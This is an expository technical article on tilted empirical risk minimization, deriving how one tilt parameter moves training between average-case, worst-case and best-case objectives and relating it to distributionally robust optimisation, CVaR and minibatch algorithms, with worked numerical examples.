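# Average-case, worst-case and best-case training as limits of one tilted risk

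## The tilted risk and its three special values

Average-case training adjusts a model to make its average error on the data as small as possible. Worst-case training does the same for the largest error, and best-case training for the smallest. The tilted risk is a formula that covers all three, with one adjustable number, t. It equals the average error at t = 0, approaches the largest error as t goes to plus infinity, and approaches the smallest as t goes to minus infinity. Other values of t give other ways of training.

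A model's *parameters*, written together as θ, are the numbers that training can change. In a formula that predicts the price of a flat from its floor area, they might be a base price and a price per square metre. The *training set* consists of the N examples used to choose θ, here N past sales. A *loss* is a number that measures how badly the model does on one example, such as the squared gap between the predicted price and the real one. Each θ gives N losses, ℓ₁(θ) to ℓ_N(θ), and training requires a way to combine them into a single number.

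Most machine learning minimises the average loss. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and the parameters that minimise the average loss are the ERM solution. The min-max solution minimises the largest loss, and the min-min solution minimises the smallest. Minimising the smallest loss is an odd goal by itself, because a formula that gets one flat exactly right and every other flat wildly wrong has a smallest loss of zero. But the min-min solution is the limit as t goes to −∞, and moderately negative values of t are useful when some of the data are wrong, because they make large losses count for less without ignoring them.

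### Definition and limits

For any real t other than zero, Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, define the tilted risk as

$$R_t(\theta)=\frac1t\log\frac{e^{t\ell_1(\theta)}+e^{t\ell_2(\theta)}+\cdots+e^{t\ell_N(\theta)}}{N},$$

with the natural logarithm, and they set R₀ equal to the average loss. The number t is the *tilt*. To compute the formula, multiply each loss by t, exponentiate, take the average, undo the exponential with a logarithm and divide by t. When t is positive, the exponential stretches large losses much more than small ones, so the large ones dominate the average. When t is negative, large losses turn into numbers close to zero and the small losses dominate instead.

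The limits follow from counting terms. Let M be the largest loss and take t positive. The sum contains the term e^{tM}, and none of its N terms exceeds that one, so the sum lies between e^{tM} and N·e^{tM}. Dividing by N, taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

$$M-\frac{\log N}{t}\;\le\;R_t\;\le\;M\qquad(t>0).$$

For negative t the smallest loss, m, supplies the largest term. The same steps work, except that dividing by a negative number reverses the inequalities:

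$$m\;\le\;R_t\;\le\;m+\frac{\log N}{|t|}\qquad(t<0).$$

Both margins shrink to zero as |t| grows, which proves the two infinite limits. When t is near zero, e^{tℓ} is roughly 1 + tℓ, so the average inside the logarithm is roughly 1 plus t times the mean loss. Its logarithm is roughly t times the mean loss, and dividing by t leaves the mean loss. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) proves the same three limits, using L'Hôpital's rule at zero, and notes that they already appeared in earlier work on risk measures.

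The bounds are more useful than the limits alone because they give a tilt large enough to come within any chosen distance of the limit. The logarithm of N grows slowly, from 6.9 for a thousand examples to 13.8 for a million. With a million examples, a tilt of 140 is always enough to bring the tilted risk within 0.1 of the largest loss.

Suppose a model has losses of 0, 1 and 3 on three training examples. The table gives its tilted risk at five tilts, along with each example's weight, which is its share of influence on training at that tilt.

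| t | Tilted risk | Weight of loss 0 | Weight of loss 1 | Weight of loss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.11 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| −1 | 0.75 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| 0 | 1.33 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.042 | 0.114 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 2.89 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

At t = 10 the lower bound is 3 − (log 3)/10, or 2.89, and the tilted risk sits almost exactly on it.

### The gradient and the tilted weights

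Training usually works by gradient descent. The gradient of a quantity is the direction in which changing θ raises it fastest, and the computer repeatedly takes a small step the opposite way. For the tilted risk, the chain rule gives the gradient in one line. The derivative of the logarithm puts the sum of exponentials in the denominator, the derivative of each exponential brings down a factor of t, and that factor cancels the 1/t in front:

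$$\nabla R_t(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta),\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\,t\,\ell_i(\theta)}}{\sum_{j}e^{\,t\,\ell_j(\theta)}}.$$

So the gradient is a weighted average of the examples' own gradients. The weights w_i, called the *tilted weights*, are positive and add up to one. At t = 0 each of them equals 1/N, which gives ordinary ERM. The ratio of two examples' weights is e raised to the power of t times the difference between their losses. In the example, at t = 1, the example with loss 3 has e³, or about 20, times the weight of the example with loss 0. At t = −1, the example with loss 0 has about 20 times the weight of the example with loss 3.

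The weights change during training because the losses change. When the model learns to fit an example, that example loses influence under a positive tilt and gains influence under a negative one. A negative tilt therefore reinforces whatever the model already does well.

As t grows, the weights also approach their limits much faster than the risk does. At t = 10, the worst of the three examples has all the weight to within a few parts in a billion, while the tilted risk is still 0.11 below the largest loss. This shortfall usually has little effect on which θ minimizes the risk. When one example is clearly the worst, the shortfall is almost exactly (log N)/t for any θ, and subtracting a constant from an objective does not change which θ minimizes it.

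Computing the denominator of w_i requires the loss on every training example, but large models are trained on small random batches. In their 2023 paper, Li and colleagues therefore keep a running estimate of the average of e^{tℓ}. At each step, their algorithm draws two independent batches, updates the estimate with one, and uses the estimate to weight the gradients of the other. Their solvers took no more than two to three times as long as ERM in the cases they studied.

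Everything so far also applies to groups of examples, such as the patients of one hospital or the photographs from one camera. In the 2020 paper, Li and colleagues replace each example's loss with the average loss of its group and weight each group by its size. The limit at plus infinity is then the loss of the worst group, however small, but the group's size still matters at any finite tilt. If the worst group holds a share p of the data, the counting argument above puts the tilted risk at a positive tilt t within log(1/p)/t of that group's loss. A group with one per cent of the examples therefore dominates only when t is well above 4.6 divided by the gap between its loss and the others'.

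### Why the risk never falls as t rises

In the table the tilted risk goes up with t, and it always does. Write μ(s) for the average of the losses under the tilted weights at tilt s. The derivative with respect to t of the logarithm in the definition is exactly μ(t), and the logarithm is zero at t = 0, so

$$R_t=\frac{1}{t}\int_0^t\mu(s)\,ds.$$

The tilted risk at t is the average of the weighted mean μ(s) over all tilts s between 0 and t. This is not the same as the weighted mean at t. In the example at t = 1, the weighted mean is 2.65 and the tilted risk is 2.07. The derivative of μ(s) is the variance of the losses under the tilted weights, which is never negative. So μ(s) never decreases as s increases, and neither does the tilted risk as t increases. The tilted risk stays constant only if all the losses are equal.

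Li and colleagues state this result for generalised linear models, a class built from the standard families of probability distributions. The argument above doesn't need that restriction, because for a fixed θ the losses are just N numbers, whether a straight line or a neural network produced them. Since the inequality holds at every θ, the lowest achievable tilted risk also never falls as t rises.

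The same integral shows what a small tilt does. Near zero, μ(s) is approximately the mean loss plus s times the ordinary variance of the losses. Averaging s between 0 and t gives t/2, hence

$$R_t\;\approx\;\text{mean loss}+\frac{t}{2}\times\text{variance of the losses}.$$

A small positive tilt therefore penalizes uneven losses, and a small negative tilt rewards them. Li and colleagues loosely describe the extra term as t times the variance, but the exact coefficient is t/2, which matters when matching a tilt to an existing variance penalty. In the example, the variance is 14/9. At t = 0.1 the approximation gives 1.411, and the true value is 1.412. At t = 1 it gives 2.11, still close to the true value of 2.07. At t = 10 it gives 9.1, three times the largest loss, so the approximation is useless for strong tilts.

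Roughly speaking, training with a larger t makes a model's losses more even. Li and colleagues stated in 2020 that the variance of the losses at the solution never increases with t. Their 2023 theorem is narrower. It shows that a slight increase in t lowers the variance as measured with the tilted weights at that t. This matches the ordinary variance only around t = 0, so we can safely say only that, again for generalised linear models, a small positive tilt gives more even losses than ERM does.

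For negative t, the gap between the average and the tilted risk is also bounded, even when the losses have infinite variance. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* for the population version, which replaces the average over the training set with the expectation over the source of the data. They assume that the expectation of ℓ^{1+ε} is at most κ^{1+ε} for some ε between 0 and 1. The expected loss then exceeds the tilted risk by at most |t|^ε·κ^{1+ε}. With ε = 1 this bound is |t|κ², proportional to |t|, as in the expansion. No similar bound holds for positive t under this assumption, because a heavy-tailed loss can make the expectation of e^{tℓ} infinite.

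### The units of t

An exponent has to be a pure number, so t has units of one over loss. If the loss is in euros, t is measured per euro. Multiplying every loss by a constant c has the same effect on the weights as multiplying t by c. In the flat-price formula with squared error, switching from thousands of euros to euros multiplies every loss by a million, so a tilt of 1 in the old units becomes a tilt of 0.000001 in the new ones. Adding a constant to every loss shifts the tilted risk by that constant but does not change the weights.

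A value of t therefore means little by itself. It is easier to interpret 1/t, which is the difference in loss that multiplies an example's relative weight by e (about 2.7). If the losses spread over a range much smaller than 1/t, training is close to ERM. If the range is much larger than 1/t, one or two examples get almost all the weight. The losses 0, 1 and 3 have a standard deviation of 1.25, so t = 1 is already a strong tilt for them. The spread of the losses usually shrinks as a model improves, so a fixed t often produces a weaker tilt later in training.

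In their 2020 experiments, Li and colleagues chose positive tilts by trying a list of values from 0.1 to 200 on held-out data, and used −2 for every negative tilt. In 2023, Li and colleagues reported results with t = 0.1 for a linear classifier on data from 23 vehicle sensors and with t = 100 for a neural network that tells handwritten fours from nines. The thousandfold difference in t does not measure how much closer the second experiment was to worst-case training, because the losses differ, and the first experiment applies the tilt to whole devices while the second deals with a shortage of one class.

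Large tilts can also cause numerical overflow. At t = 200, a loss of 4 requires computing e⁸⁰⁰, which is too large for double-precision arithmetic. The usual remedy is to subtract the largest loss from every loss first and add it back at the end, which does not change the result.

### The limit of the objective and the limit of its minimisers

The bounds above apply to the tilted risk at a given θ. They do not by themselves determine where the θ returned by training goes as t grows.

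Part of the answer is easy, because the bound (log N)/t is the same for every θ. Let θ_t minimise the tilted risk at some positive t, let θ* be a min-max solution, and write M(θ) for the largest loss at θ. Then

$$M(\theta_t)\;\le\;R_t(\theta_t)+\frac{\log N}{t}\;\le\;R_t(\theta^*)+\frac{\log N}{t}\;\le\;M(\theta^*)+\frac{\log N}{t}.$$

The first step rearranges the lower bound, the second holds because θ_t minimises R_t, and the third uses the upper bound. So the worst loss of the tilted solution exceeds the best achievable worst loss by at most (log N)/t. When t is negative, the same bound holds for the smallest loss, with |t| in place of t.

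This is a statement about losses, though, and several θ can share the same largest loss. Suppose there are only two models, with losses (0, 0, 3) and (3, 3, 3). Both have a largest loss of 3, so both are min-max solutions. The first has the lower tilted risk at every finite positive t, for example 2.89 against 3.00 at t = 10. Minimising the tilted risk while raising t therefore always leads to the first model, while a program that minimises the largest loss directly could return either. In general, the minimisers of the tilted risk may approach only some of the minimisers of the largest loss. Here *min-max solution* always means any minimiser of the largest loss, and *min-min solution* any minimiser of the smallest loss. Ties are normal as t → −∞, since any θ that fits at least one example perfectly has a smallest loss of zero.

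Whether gradient descent finds the minimiser of the tilted risk depends partly on the sign of t. The curvature of the tilted risk is the weighted average of the curvatures of the individual losses, plus t times the weighted covariance of their gradients. When t is positive, the covariance term can only add curvature. If every loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), the tilted risk is therefore convex too, and gradient descent with suitable step sizes moves toward the global minimum. But the maximum curvature grows in proportion to t as t becomes large, as Li and colleagues show, so the steps have to get smaller. When t is negative, the covariance term subtracts curvature, and separate valleys can appear even if every individual loss is convex. The valley that training ends in then depends on where it started.

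### Where the idea comes from

Statisticians have long used exponential tilting, which multiplies a probability distribution by e^{tx} and rescales it to sum to one. They use it mainly to simulate rare events, by sampling from a tilted distribution in which the event is common and then correcting for the tilt. Applying the same operation to the training set, with the loss as x, gives the tilted weights. Insurance mathematicians call exponential tilting the Esscher transform, as does *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026).

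In finance the formula is called the *entropic risk*, with an expectation over possible outcomes in place of the tilted risk's average over examples. Suppose someone faces a loss of 0, 1 or 3 with equal chances, and their dislike of a loss ℓ grows exponentially, as e^{tℓ}. The entropic risk is the certain loss that this person finds exactly as bad as the gamble. At t = 1 they would accept a certain loss of up to 2.07 to avoid the gamble, whose average loss is 1.33. The idea reached sequential decision-making, and through it control theory, early on. Aminian and colleagues cite a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson for it. Writers on entropic risk usually restrict t to positive values, which describe an aversion to risk.

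Optimisation researchers use the same formula to approximate the maximum of several smooth functions. That maximum has kinks wherever a different function becomes the largest, and gradient methods handle kinks badly. The tilted risk at a large positive t is a smooth approximation with an error of at most (log N)/t. Kort and Bertsekas introduced an exponential penalty for constrained problems in 1972. Xu (1999), in *Smoothing Method for Minimax Problems*, used that penalty to build a method for minimising a maximum, and Pee and Royset (2011), in *On Solving Large-Scale Finite Minimax Problems using Exponential Smoothing*, applied the approach to large problems.

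Machine learning researchers made little use of these ideas before 2020. One exception was a 2013 method by Wang and colleagues for regression with outliers, which amounts to a negative tilt but covers only squared error. In a 2021 conference paper, Li and colleagues treated positive and negative tilts as one family for general losses and tested both on practical problems. Their longer 2023 paper works out the properties of the entropic risk for negative t and relates positive t to distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set around the data. Other researchers have since applied tilting to private learning, image segmentation and learning from logged decisions.

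## How tilting relates to distributionally robust optimisation

A model may be used on a different mix of cases from the one it was trained on. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic model may treat a higher proportion of elderly patients than the training data contain. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) prepares for such changes by training against the worst distribution in a set around the data. A positive tilt does the same for the set of reweighted versions of the training data within some KL divergence of equal weights. A negative tilt uses the most favourable reweighting instead of the worst.

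### An adversary for positive t and an ally for negative t

Let q₁ to q_N be any weights on the examples that are non-negative and add up to one, and let u stand for equal weights of 1/N. The KL divergence of q from u is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|u)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i\log(Nq_i).$$

It is zero when the weights are equal and reaches its largest possible value, log N, when one example has all the weight.

The definition of the tilted weights w implies that log(N·w_i) = t(ℓ_i − R_t). Putting this into the KL divergence of q from w and rearranging gives an identity that holds for every q and every t except zero:

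$$R_t=\sum_i q_i\ell_i-\frac{1}{t}\mathrm{KL}(q\|u)+\frac{1}{t}\mathrm{KL}(q\|w).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and the last one is zero only when q = w. For positive t, the first two terms together therefore never exceed R_t, and they equal it at q = w. For negative t, they never fall below it. Hence

$$R_t=\max_q\Big\{\sum_i q_i\ell_i-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\|u)}{t}\Big\}\;(t>0),\qquad R_t=\min_q\Big\{\sum_i q_i\ell_i+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\|u)}{|t|}\Big\}\;(t<0).$$

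The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves the formula for positive t and traces it to a result of Donsker and Varadhan. *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* gives the formula for both positive and negative t.

Training with a positive tilt is therefore a game in which the trainer chooses θ to make the loss small and an imagined adversary chooses the weights to make it large. The adversary's penalty is 1/t per unit of KL divergence, so uneven weights are penalised less as t grows. In the limit the penalty vanishes, the adversary puts all the weight on the worst example, and the trainer minimises a maximum, which gives the name "min-max". With a negative tilt, an ally chooses the weights to make the loss small, with a penalty of 1/|t| per unit. This case is called "min-min" because the trainer and the ally both minimise.

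For the losses 0, 1 and 3 again, with t = 1, equal weights give the adversary 1.33 with no penalty. Putting all the weight on the worst example gives 3 minus a penalty of log 3, or 1.90. The tilted weights give 2.646 minus a penalty of 0.574, or 2.07, which is the tilted risk.

The two formulas also give a second reason why only positive tilts preserve convexity. For fixed weights, the expression in braces is convex in θ whenever the losses are. The maximum of convex functions is also convex, but their minimum may not be, because it can have several separate local minima.

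Because an ally chooses the weights at negative t, training can safely alternate between computing the tilted weights for the current θ and minimising the loss under those fixed weights. Neither step can raise the tilted risk, although the method may settle in a local minimum that is not the global one. The method has no such guarantee at positive t, because the adversary can undo the reduction in loss by changing the weights.

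### From a penalty to a radius

DRO usually limits the adversary's KL divergence instead of charging for it. The *KL ball* of radius r contains all weights q with KL(q‖u) ≤ r, and the worst expected loss in the ball is

$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(q\|u)\le r}\;\sum_i q_i\ell_i\;=\;\min_{t>0}\Big\{R_t+\frac{r}{t}\Big\}.$$

(For a large enough radius the minimum on the right is only approached, as t goes to infinity.)

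One direction is immediate. For any q in the ball and any positive t, the variational formula says that the weighted loss is at most R_t + KL(q‖u)/t, which is at most R_t + r/t. For the other direction, differentiate the right-hand side with respect to t. The result is

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w\|u)-r}{t^2}.$$

Unless all the losses are equal, the divergence of the tilted weights w rises from zero as t increases, so for a moderate radius r it equals r at exactly one t. At that t, w lies in the ball and its expected loss is R_t + r/t, so the two sides are equal. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) obtains the same condition for worst-case rewards, with the signs reversed.

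In the example, a ball of radius 0.574 corresponds to t = 1. The worst expected loss in that ball is 2.65, which is the tilted risk, 2.07, plus the radius.

Because the divergence rises with t, bisection can find the tilt that matches a given radius. *RAD-TFM* (2026) does this while training models for tabular data on artificial datasets. It gives more weight to the kinds of dataset on which the model lags furthest behind other methods, and sets the radius to a tenth of the largest possible divergence. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) likewise chooses a new tilt at each step when training language models.

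A radius is easier to choose than a tilt because it has no units. With a fixed radius, rescaling the losses leaves the worst-case weights unchanged, and t rises automatically as the losses shrink during training.

The two approaches still lead to the same solutions. Minimising the worst-case risk over θ means minimising R_t + r/t over θ and t together. At the best pair, θ must minimise R_t for that t, since r/t doesn't depend on θ. So, as Li and colleagues also note, each DRO solution is a tilted solution for some t, provided the radius is small enough for a finite t to match it. If the losses are convex, each tilted solution also solves the DRO problem whose radius is the divergence of its tilted weights. Without convexity, some tilted solutions may not solve the DRO problem for any radius.

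*Optimistic optimisation* minimises the expected loss under the most favourable distribution near the data. By the same argument, the lowest expected loss in the ball is the maximum of R_t + r/t over negative t. The link between solutions is weaker here. When the losses are smooth and a finite t matches the radius, the gradient of the matching tilted risk is zero at an optimistic solution, but the solution need not minimise that risk.

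### What the ball contains

At a radius of log N, the ball contains every possible weighting, including all the weight on one example, so the worst expected loss is the largest loss. Constrained DRO therefore reaches the min-max solution at a finite radius, while the penalised version reaches it only as t goes to infinity. If k examples tie for the largest loss, a radius of log(N/k) is enough. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) proves more generally that, with unequal starting probabilities, the worst outcome alone determines the worst case once the radius exceeds minus the logarithm of that outcome's probability.

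Spreading the weight evenly over a share α of the examples gives a KL divergence of log(1/α). A KL ball of radius 1 therefore lets the adversary discard all but the worst 37 per cent of the data, and a radius of 3 all but the worst 5 per cent. This is why finance researchers index the same quantity by a share instead of a radius. The *entropic value-at-risk* at tail share α is the worst expected loss over a KL ball of radius log(1/α), as *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) sets out.

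But KL balls are seriously limited as protection against change, because they contain only reweightings of the examples already in the data. If no patient in the training set has a certain disease, no distribution in the ball will include it, whatever the radius. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* calls this a blind spot and replaces KL with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, so the ball can include new cases.

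There is also a problem with the idea that the ball should contain the true distribution. For a continuous quantity such as blood pressure, the true distribution is infinitely far in KL divergence from any finite sample, so no finite radius is enough. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe another justification, in which a small ball works as a penalty on variable losses. To see this for KL, replace R_t by its small-t expansion. The quantity to minimise over t becomes the mean loss plus t/2 times the variance plus r/t. Its lowest value is

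$$\text{mean loss}+\sqrt{2r\times\text{variance}},$$

at t = √(2r/variance). With losses of 0, 1 and 3 and a radius of 0.01, this gives 1.510, and the exact answer is 1.511. The survey shows that the formula is exact at every radius when the losses follow a normal distribution. Papamichalis, Ruane and colleagues (2026), in *Decision—Theoretic Robustness for Network Models*, find the same square-root growth when they apply KL balls to statistical models of networks.

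### Other routes from the average to the maximum

The best-known alternative to tilting for moving between the average loss and the largest is the *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the mean of the worst share α of the losses. CVaR equals the average at α = 1 and the maximum once α is 1/N or less. It is also a form of DRO in which the adversary cannot give any example a weight above 1/(αN). Weights within this cap have a KL divergence of at most log(1/α), so CVaR never exceeds the entropic value-at-risk at the same α. For the losses 0, 1 and 3 with α = 2/3, CVaR is 2 and the entropic value-at-risk is 2.45.

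When αN is a whole number k, CVaR is the average of the k largest losses, which machine learning researchers call the *average top-k loss*. Each training step uses only the k worst examples, so a slight change in an example's loss can take it from full influence to none, which never happens at a finite tilt.

Two other common sets measure distance by chi-square divergence and total variation. The chi-square divergence is the average of (Nq_i − 1)². Within a chi-square ball, the worst-case weights are zero below some loss threshold and increase linearly with the loss above it. Total variation is the share of weight that has to move to get from one distribution to the other. With a total-variation limit, the adversary moves weight from the lowest-loss examples to the highest-loss one and leaves the other weights unchanged.

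The table compares the worst-case weights for losses of 0, 1 and 3. In each row, the limit on the adversary makes the worst expected loss exactly 2.

| Limit on the adversary | Weight of loss 0 | Weight of loss 1 | Weight of loss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (tilting) | 0.165 | 0.252 | 0.583 |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.571 |
| Cap on each weight (CVaR) | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
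| Total variation | 0.111 | 0.333 | 0.556 |

The objective has the same value in all four rows, but the gradients differ, so training moves θ in different directions. KL and chi-square are the most similar pair. When r is small, a KL ball of radius r and a chi-square ball of radius 2r both add almost exactly √(2r × variance) to the mean. They differ more when a few losses are very large, because the KL weights grow exponentially with the loss and the chi-square weights grow only linearly.

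None of these routes goes below the average, so none has a counterpart to a negative tilt. *Minimizing Close-k Aggregate Loss Improves Classification* (He and Zou, 2018) gives an example where this matters. A linear classifier has to separate n negative examples at x = −1 from n positive ones at x = 1, but there are also two outliers, a negative example at x = M and a positive one at x = −M, where M is very large. Placing the boundary at zero and classifying points to its right as positive misclassifies only the two outliers, whereas minimising the average loss reverses the classifier and misclassifies the other 2n examples.

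He and Zou say that the average top-k loss reverses the boundary for every k. With the logistic loss, this is true only when k is larger than 2n. For smaller k, the best classifier gives every example a score of zero and so classifies nothing. No k recovers the sensible boundary, but a tilt of −2 does when n is large. With the logistic loss, minimising the tilted risk at t = −2 means maximising the sum of the squared probabilities that the model assigns to the correct labels, so it is worth giving up two examples to fit 2n others.

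The mean of the lowest share of the losses could cover the range from the smallest loss to the average. The *value-at-risk*, the loss that only a share α of examples exceed, covers the whole range from the smallest loss to the largest. But it is a single quantile, so it jumps as θ changes and is hard to minimise. Li and colleagues propose a smoother upper bound on it, the *tilted value-at-risk*, which they compute by searching over both positive and negative t. This bound is at least as tight as the entropic value-at-risk. When α is near 1, it is also closer to the value-at-risk than CVaR is, because it and the value-at-risk both approach the minimum loss while CVaR approaches the average.

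### Tilting over groups and at two levels

An adversary who can reweight single examples will often pick mislabelled ones, since these tend to have large losses. Tilting over groups prevents this. The adversary can change only the weight of each hospital or camera as a whole, and the examples within a group keep equal weights. If p_g is group g's share of the data and L_g its average loss, the variational formula becomes

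$$\frac{1}{t}\log\sum_g p_g e^{tL_g}=\max_q\Big\{\sum_g q_gL_g-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)}{t}\Big\}\qquad(t>0).$$

As t goes to infinity, this becomes worst-group training (group DRO). The set of distributions is much smaller than before, because it contains only mixtures of the known groups. That makes the adversary more realistic if future data will differ in their mix of groups, but the training doesn't protect a subgroup that nobody has labelled.

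Li and colleagues combine both kinds of tilt. They first compute a tilted risk R_g(τ) within each group, using an inner tilt τ, and then tilt over groups with t:

$$J(t,\tau)=\frac{1}{t}\log\sum_g p_g\,e^{\,t\,R_g(\tau)}.$$

The weight of an example is the tilted weight of its group times its own tilted weight within the group. Setting τ = 0 gives the group tilt above, and setting τ = t gives the ordinary tilt over examples. The most useful combination is a positive t with a negative τ, where an adversary shifts weight towards high-loss groups while the negative τ reduces the weight of high-loss examples within each group.

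Suppose group A has four examples, three with loss 0 and a mislabelled one with loss 4, while group B has two examples, each with loss 1.5. The model really is worse on group B. The next table gives the resulting weights.

| Tilt | Mislabelled example in A | Other three in A | Both in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over examples, t = 2 | 98.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Over groups, t = 2, τ = 0 | 10.6% | 31.8% | 57.6% |
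| Two levels, t = 2, τ = −2 | 0.001% | 11.7% | 88.3% |

Only the two-level tilt concentrates on group B and ignores the wrong label. However, if the large losses in a small group come from rare but valid cases, the inner tilt will ignore those cases too. The construction extends to three or more levels, as Li and colleagues point out, but each level adds a number to tune.

### Solving the tilted problem

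When the data are small enough, training can use all of them at every step. Li and colleagues' *batch* algorithm computes every loss, turns the losses into tilted weights and takes one step along the weighted gradient. For positive t and strongly convex losses (bowls with at least some minimum curvature β), each step multiplies the remaining gap to the optimum by at most

$$1-\frac{\beta}{C_1+C_2t},$$

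where C₁ and C₂ do not depend on t. For large t, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to t.

The tilted solution's largest loss is within (log N)/t of the min-max solution's, so halving that margin requires twice the tilt and about twice as many steps. Moderate tilts avoid most of these extra steps.

At negative t, the difficulty is the extra local minima. The step size is not a problem, because the upward curvature never exceeds the largest curvature of the individual losses. Li and colleagues start at t = 0, where a convex problem has no separate local minima, and gradually lower t while following the solution. This worked well in their experiments, but it does not guarantee finding the global minimum at the final t.

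With large datasets, training has to work from small random batches. The most obvious approach is to compute the tilted risk of each batch and follow its gradient, but this minimises a different objective. Let R_t^B be the tilted risk of a random batch B. The batch average of e^{tℓ} is correct in expectation, but the logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the expected logarithm of that average is at most the logarithm of the full average. Dividing by t gives, for positive and negative t respectively,

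$$\text{mean loss}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[R_t^B]\;\le\;R_t,\qquad R_t\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[R_t^B]\;\le\;\text{mean loss}.$$

The outer bounds hold because a batch's tilted risk is at least its mean loss for positive t and at most its mean loss for negative t. Tilting within batches therefore moves the objective closer to the average loss for either sign of t. With batches of one example, the objective is exactly ERM at every t, since the tilted risk of a single example is its loss.

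The losses 0, 1 and 3 form three possible batches of two. At t = 1, the batches' tilted risks average 1.80, between the mean loss of 1.33 and the full tilted risk of 2.07. As t goes to infinity, this average approaches the expected maximum loss in a batch. The three maxima are 1, 3 and 3, so the limit is 2.33, and no value of t can raise the average to the overall maximum loss of 3.

The gap is much wider in a realistic case, such as a million examples split into batches of 100. The worst example appears in one batch out of 10,000, so even an infinite tilt gives it only a ten-thousandth of the total weight. The worst one per cent of examples include the highest loss in about 63 per cent of batches. Infinite tilting within batches of size b is therefore closer to CVaR with α = 1/b than to min-max training, and changing the batch size changes the objective.

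For large batches and moderate positive t, expanding the logarithm gives an estimate of the shortfall:

$$R_t-\mathbb{E}[R_t^B]\;\approx\;\frac{N\sum_i w_i^2-1}{2\,t\,b}.$$

The sum in the numerator is 1/N when the weights are equal and 1 when a single example has all the weight. So the shortfall is small only if a typical batch contains many of the examples that the tilt weights heavily. CVaR has the same problem. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) shows that the batch version never exceeds the full objective in expectation and that, for bounded losses and batch size b, its error is at most of order 1/√(αb). With α = 0.01 and a batch of 100, αb is 1, so the bound is uninformative.

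The remedy is to normalise the weights over the whole dataset, and the running estimate in Li and colleagues' stochastic algorithm does this approximately. The algorithm averages across batches before taking the logarithm, so the estimate avoids the bias as long as θ changes slowly. Their proof needs the two independent batches, but using one batch for both purposes worked about as well in their tests.

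The theoretical guarantee for this algorithm is much weaker than the one for the batch version. The error bound is inversely proportional to the number of steps, but it contains a factor of e raised to 2t times the range of the losses. With t = 1 and a range of 5, that factor is about 22,000. Li and colleagues suspect that the exponential is an artefact of their proof, because in an experiment on credit data, larger tilts slowed training but not exponentially. However, that experiment tilted over only two groups, whose losses are far easier to track than a million individual losses.

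In *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling*, Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren (2020) change which examples enter the batch instead of how much each one counts. Their method stores the most recent loss of every training example. At each step it draws a batch with probabilities equal to the tilted weights of the stored losses, takes an ordinary gradient step and updates the stored losses of the examples it drew. If the stored losses were up to date, the expected gradient would equal the gradient of the tilted risk. The method has to store N extra numbers and pass over them once per step, but it doesn't have to run the model on the whole dataset.

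The stored losses go out of date, especially for examples that the sampler rarely picks. At t = 10, an example whose stored loss is 1 below another's is about 22,000 times less likely to be picked, so if its loss rises, the stored value may not be updated for a long time. Fidon and colleagues argue that the problem partly corrects itself, because the other examples become more likely to be picked as the model improves on the hard ones. They also offer an optional correction that multiplies each drawn example's gradient by e raised to t times the change in its loss, within fixed limits to keep training stable.

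For the version without that correction, they prove that a sufficiently wide neural network with a small enough step size will, with high probability, reach a point where the gradient of the tilted risk is close to zero, though this point need not be the minimum. In a test on brain scans, the method reduced the interquartile range of the accuracy scores by 2 per cent for two of the tumour regions the network had to outline.

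## Finding the centre of a set of numbers

The simplest learning problem has no inputs and one parameter, a number θ that represents a list of numbers. Suppose the list is 0, 1, 1, 2, 11 and the loss is squared, so that a number x on the list has loss (θ − x)². The average-case, worst-case and best-case solutions can then be worked out by hand.

The average loss equals 16.4 + (θ − 3)², so the ERM solution is the mean, 3. The largest loss comes from 0 or 11, whichever is further from θ, so the min-max solution is their midpoint, 5.5, which statisticians call the midrange. The smallest loss is zero whenever θ equals a number on the list, so 0, 1, 2 and 11 are all min-min solutions.

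| θ | Average loss | Median loss | Largest loss | Variance of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a min-min solution) | 20.4 | 1 | 100 | 1584.24 |
| 3 (ERM) | 16.4 | 4 | 64 | 573.04 |
| 5.5 (min-max) | 22.65 | 20.25 | 30.25 | 47.04 |

Moving from the mean to the midrange more than halves the largest loss, but the median loss rises fivefold because the midrange is far from every number on the list. The value 1 fits four of the five numbers well but not the fifth. However, 11 is also a min-min solution, with an average loss of 80.4, so the smallest loss alone is no reason to prefer 1.

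### The path between the three solutions

The gradient of the tilted risk is zero when

$$\theta=\sum_i w_i x_i,\qquad w_i\propto e^{\,t(\theta-x_i)^2}.$$

So the tilted solution is always a weighted mean of the data, but the weights depend on θ. Solving the equation numerically gives the following path.

| t | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
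| Tilted solution | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.39 | 2.03 | 3 | 3.77 | 5.29 | 5.50 |

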